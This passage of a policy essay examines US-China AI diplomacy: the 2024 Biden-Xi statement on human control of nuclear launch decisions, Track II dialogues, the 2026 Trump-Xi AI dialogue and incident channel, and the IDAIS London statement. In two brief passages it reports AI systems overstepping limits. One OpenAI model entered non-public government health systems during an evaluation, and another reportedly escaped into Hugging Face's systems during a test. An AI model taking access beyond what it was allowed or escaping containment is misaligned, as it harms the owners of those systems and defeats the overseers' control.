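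| Biden-Xi readouts, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Xi agreed |

The difference matters because an AI system can influence a decision without making it. If a system misreads satellite data and reports incoming missiles, a president might believe the report and order a launch. That would be consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed, because a human made the decision. Their statement does not cover early warning or software that recommends options to a commander. This is why an article in War on the Rocks, a security publication, argued that preventing AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

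A broader promise would be harder to agree on. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) suggests that the two countries break the process of using nuclear weapons into steps, identify the risks at each one, and look for limits both could accept.

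The leaders also did not say how either country could verify the other's compliance. Sullivan later pointed out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. The sentence also did not legally bind the next president. On the day of the meeting, a reporter asked whether Donald Trump's incoming team would carry it out, and Sullivan replied that he had received no assurances (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

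### Where the principle came from

Two months after Lima, Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said that the experts had found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle". Taken literally, this means only that the leaders agreed with the experts. Others have claimed more. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of discussions in the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the decision. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traced the agreement to the publication of the glossary.

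Forrest's version is the easiest to rule out because the glossary appeared in August 2024, when officials had been negotiating for months, and its first six terms dealt with autonomy and weapons in general.

The broader claim does poorly on the first question in the test of influence, whether the idea is specific, because almost anyone worried about AI and nuclear weapons would propose it. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree".

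The order of events also weakens the case for Track II influence, at least on the American side. The Pentagon published its policy in 2022, and Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment. In February 2023 American diplomats included that commitment in a draft declaration on military AI, but later removed it because some governments were not ready to accept it. In June 2023 Sullivan suggested that nuclear powers could agree to keep "a human in the loop", according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. All of this happened before Brookings disclosed what the experts had agreed. The experts may have agreed privately some years earlier, but Fu and Allen did not include the agreement in their 2020 findings.

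The US government therefore did not need to take the principle from a think tank. The idea may even have passed from the government to the dialogue. Kahl was the undersecretary of defense for policy when the Pentagon published the 2022 review, and he joined the dialogue afterwards. An American team led by a former official of that rank would naturally present its government's position.

The Chinese side is harder to judge. Beijing had made no comparable commitment before Lima, so Chinese experts accepted the principle before their government did publicly. The idea could have reached the government through Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who would have known whom to brief. However, no participant has described a briefing or document that carried it to the officials who negotiated with Washington.

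Those officials were hearing it from the Americans anyway. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment (The Japan Times, 2024). Chhabra, who had led the delegation in Geneva, argued that summer that every country should make the same commitment. The White House had also disclosed that China was refusing to do so, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

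Sullivan's accounts also point to official diplomacy. In his 2026 article he wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Beijing was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, he explained, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would expose a difference with Moscow by agreeing. In a television interview, Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he said it took "nearly a year". In the article he called Track II talks valuable but did not connect them with the agreement.

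Sullivan and Brookings each have an interest in crediting their own talks for the Lima agreement. Sun's article is useful because he works at the Chinese institution that co-hosts the Brookings dialogue. He praises the agreement and recommends Track II dialogues as a supplement to official talks, but he does not claim that the dialogues produced it.

MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either government had to be persuaded to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. They argue that each had its own reasons to do so, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Sullivan's account of a long negotiation is consistent with this, because a government may spend a year deciding whether to announce jointly with a rival what it already does. Sullivan also said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

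If they are right, neither the diplomats nor the experts changed how either country controls its weapons. But the dialogue could have reassured Beijing that the American proposal was not a trap, or shown Washington that a narrow version might succeed. The wording of the leaders' sentence is slight evidence of this, because it covers only the decision to use the weapons, as the experts' agreement did, and not the wider set of actions in the 2022 review or the Seoul text. However, negotiators who had failed to win a broad promise would probably have settled for a narrow one without the experts' help, and Dean had also spoken simply of decisions to deploy the weapons.

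IDAIS cannot take credit for the principle, because none of the three statements it issued before the Lima meeting proposed it. The closest passage is the red line on weapons from its Beijing meeting, which covers AI that helps people design weapons of mass destruction but does not address who decides to use them.

The Biden-Xi statement most likely came from American policy, which Washington pressed on Beijing until Xi accepted a limited form of it. The Brookings-Tsinghua experts may have made that easier for him, but the evidence so far shows only that they agreed before the two governments did, not that Xi or his officials listened to them.

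## The Trump-Xi agreements on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They agreed to set up a government dialogue on it and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says they also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The two governments' accounts differ on several points.

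| Step | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Trade consultations, September | Bessent worked on an incident channel | The first AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
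| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control |

### From Beijing to Washington

During Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent announced a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists could use the newest models to disrupt the financial system. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed less, saying on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports nothing from him about a protocol or non-state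 actors.

The AI talks started after four months, in New York, on the weekend before Xi's visit to the United States. Bessent had thought they could start within four to eight weeks. They were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

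Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks in 2024. Moving AI to the trade consultations gave it to economic officials who already met often, which probably made a first exchange easier to arrange. But a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt discussion of AI safety.

After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical words, quoted together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but China's official list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026),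 uses only "AI". Specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so the American wording could mislead readers into thinking that the channel covers only such systems.

As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough to report, or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

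The same article describes an incident from June 2026 that shows why these details matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether to report the intrusion, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

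The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments will therefore also need to decide which communication line to use if an AI failure involves the armed forces.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who approves each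 strike or one who merely watches a screen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

China's readout does not confirm Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He was speaking about AI in general, and Xinhua presented this as his own view, not as an agreement with Trump. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report does not mention military AI either. It reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", but it uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's words.

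In 2024, by contrast, both governments published almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, which is compatible with China's general position, but it will be difficult to hold Beijing to a promise it has not published.

The two governments had also promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later they had not announced a date. Neither China's readout nor Bessent's reported remarks after the summit mention a session, and no public sign of one had emerged by early December. Officials may have met privately, or they may have counted the presidents' conversation as the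 promised round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The London statement

The IDAIS scientists held their fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, about four weeks before Trump went to Beijing. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The scientists focused on the risk of people using AI to attack others, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger.

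In the full text, which Tsinghua AIR published, they asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a "common threat" and to commit to preventing them. They wrote that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They predicted that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously held by states. They thought some damage was already likely because preparations had lagged.

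The scientists' main proposal on cyberattacks was that governments and developers should jointly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model crossed a threshold, the developer would have to test it before deployment and, if necessary, delay its wider release. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The scientists wanted a "legal compact" to establish these rules because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. Delay is especially important for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, because a developer cannot recall them after release.

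The scientists expected biological misuse to develop more slowly. In two years, the most advanced systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025 AI could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

They proposed restricting the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users and removing hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. They accepted that this filtering might only slow the spread of that knowledge. They also called for mandatory screening of orders by laboratories that make DNA and similar molecules. Screening can catch a dangerous order whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

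### Testing two possible cases of influence

The Beijing protocol and the London statement both express concern about powerful AI in the hands of non-state actors. The scientists drafted their statement first, but its earliest dated publication appears to be Tsinghua AIR's notice of 27 May, 12 days after the Beijing summit ended. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) followed on 3 June. IDAIS may have put the text online earlier, or a participant may have shown it to officials, but neither notice mentions a briefing.

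The shared idea is also too general to be good evidence. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit had already warned that AI might help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons. Bessent did not mention the scientists' more distinctive proposal, a legal compact on testing and delayed release, in his remarks on the protocol.

A much more likely source is the alarm in April over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials said it had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before the Beijing summit, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). One person quoted there had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier AI dialogue and found it uninterested, but said that had "all changed in the past few weeks". By the summit, Bessent's department was working with the 11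 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their systems.

China's view of Mythos also changed. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society recalls that China first treated it as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. Beijing later began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed.

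The scientists in London were probably reacting to the same events, since they described AI systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If so, both texts were responses to Mythos, and one need not have influenced the other.

Some Chinese experts wanted talks before the alarm over Mythos began. AI Safety China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for official AI talks to resume, and that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Mythos is therefore most useful for explaining why Washington became interested.

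Unofficial experts are more likely to have influenced the incident channel. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed incident reporting between national authorities. On 12 May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published three weeks before the Washington agreement, suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

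But a senior American official had already raised the idea two days before Xiao's May article, telling reporters on the Sunday before Trump's trip that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had in other areas. The Venice proposal came much earlier, but it was meant for many countries, and the channel connects only two. Chinese officials may have heard the idea from Xiao or her colleagues, but none has acknowledged it. The idea more likely came from the governments' experience with other crisis lines, which go back to the Cold War.

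The *International AI Safety Report* is more visible in the Chinese debate. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, cited it in an essay on 13 May, the day the Beijing summit began. Xiao used the report's categories of risk to organise her suggestions for the talks. This shows that scientists' work reached people who advise on Chinese policy, but it does not show that the work changed what Xi agreed to.

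### Are the official talks worth having?

The first argument for talks is that neither government can keep some of the dangers of AI within its borders. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May that Chinese models would probably soon have cyber capabilities comparable to those of Mythos, and that criminals could misuse a model wherever its developer was based. Xiao worries more about misunderstandings. If an AI system malfunctions and disrupts another country's networks, that country may have little time to work out whether it is under attack. She also cites a recent test during which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it.

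Some sceptics fear that China wants talks to slow down the United States. Bessent gave them some support when he said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. However, an incident channel does not require American companies to slow down, and the American lead does not stop criminals from stealing or misusing an American model. The lead may also be smaller than American officials would like. Xiao recalls the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come to the best American systems.

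The lead causes a different problem for the talks. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that China will not accept safety frameworks that Washington defines alone.

Distrust between the two countries is a harder objection to a crisis channel. China's vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Shortly before a technology conference in Wuzhen in November, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026)). Supporters rightly reply that rivals need crisis lines more than friends do, but an alert helps only if the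 other side believes it. A government could use the channel to pass off a cyberattack as an accident, and it might not be believed when it reports a real accident.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This could give each side some experience of receiving accurate messages from the other before an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking.

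Export controls could still strain the talks, as they did in Geneva. In September Xiao asked governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the trade and technology disputes unresolved. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. The new controls were the kind of step Xiao had advised against, though nobody has publicly linked them to the silence about the November round.

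Others may object that the talks are too weak. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In New Delhi, his administration had already rejected global oversight of AI. The alert system is a channel between two governments and needs no international regulator, which is probably why Trump could accept it. But it can only report failures. The testing and delayed releases that the London scientists wanted are meant to prevent failures, and they are the sort of guardrails that Trump has resisted.

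### What unofficial experts could supply

Governments have the authority to make agreements, but much of the expertise is in companies, universities and specialist groups. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and wants more regular contact between officials and technical experts.

One task is to agree on terms. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In its first English report from Shenzhen, Xinhua wrote that Xi had warned about the "safety risks" of AI, but in another version less than an hour later, it wrote "security risks". In an incident report, "safety" might suggest an accident and "security" an attack. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary was an early attempt to deal with such problems, and Xiao has recommended more discussion of terminology.

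Experts could also compare ways of testing models. If American and Chinese laboratories measure cyber capabilities with different tasks, a warning that a model is "high risk" may mean little to the other side. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss testing, risk classification and responsible release. Its members could compare methods without handing over their models. Cai would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

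Exercises might improve the incident channel the most. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to report an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. Xiao has suggested joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI incidents. American and Chinese teams could work through the same accident separately, then compare when each would have sent an alert and how each would have interpreted the other's. The Brookings-Tsinghua group has experience with invented crises and war games.

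These proposals depend on experts being able to meet, but Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to do so. Some may worry that attending these meetings will make it harder to travel later or cause trouble for their employers. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, as the IDAIS scientists did in London.
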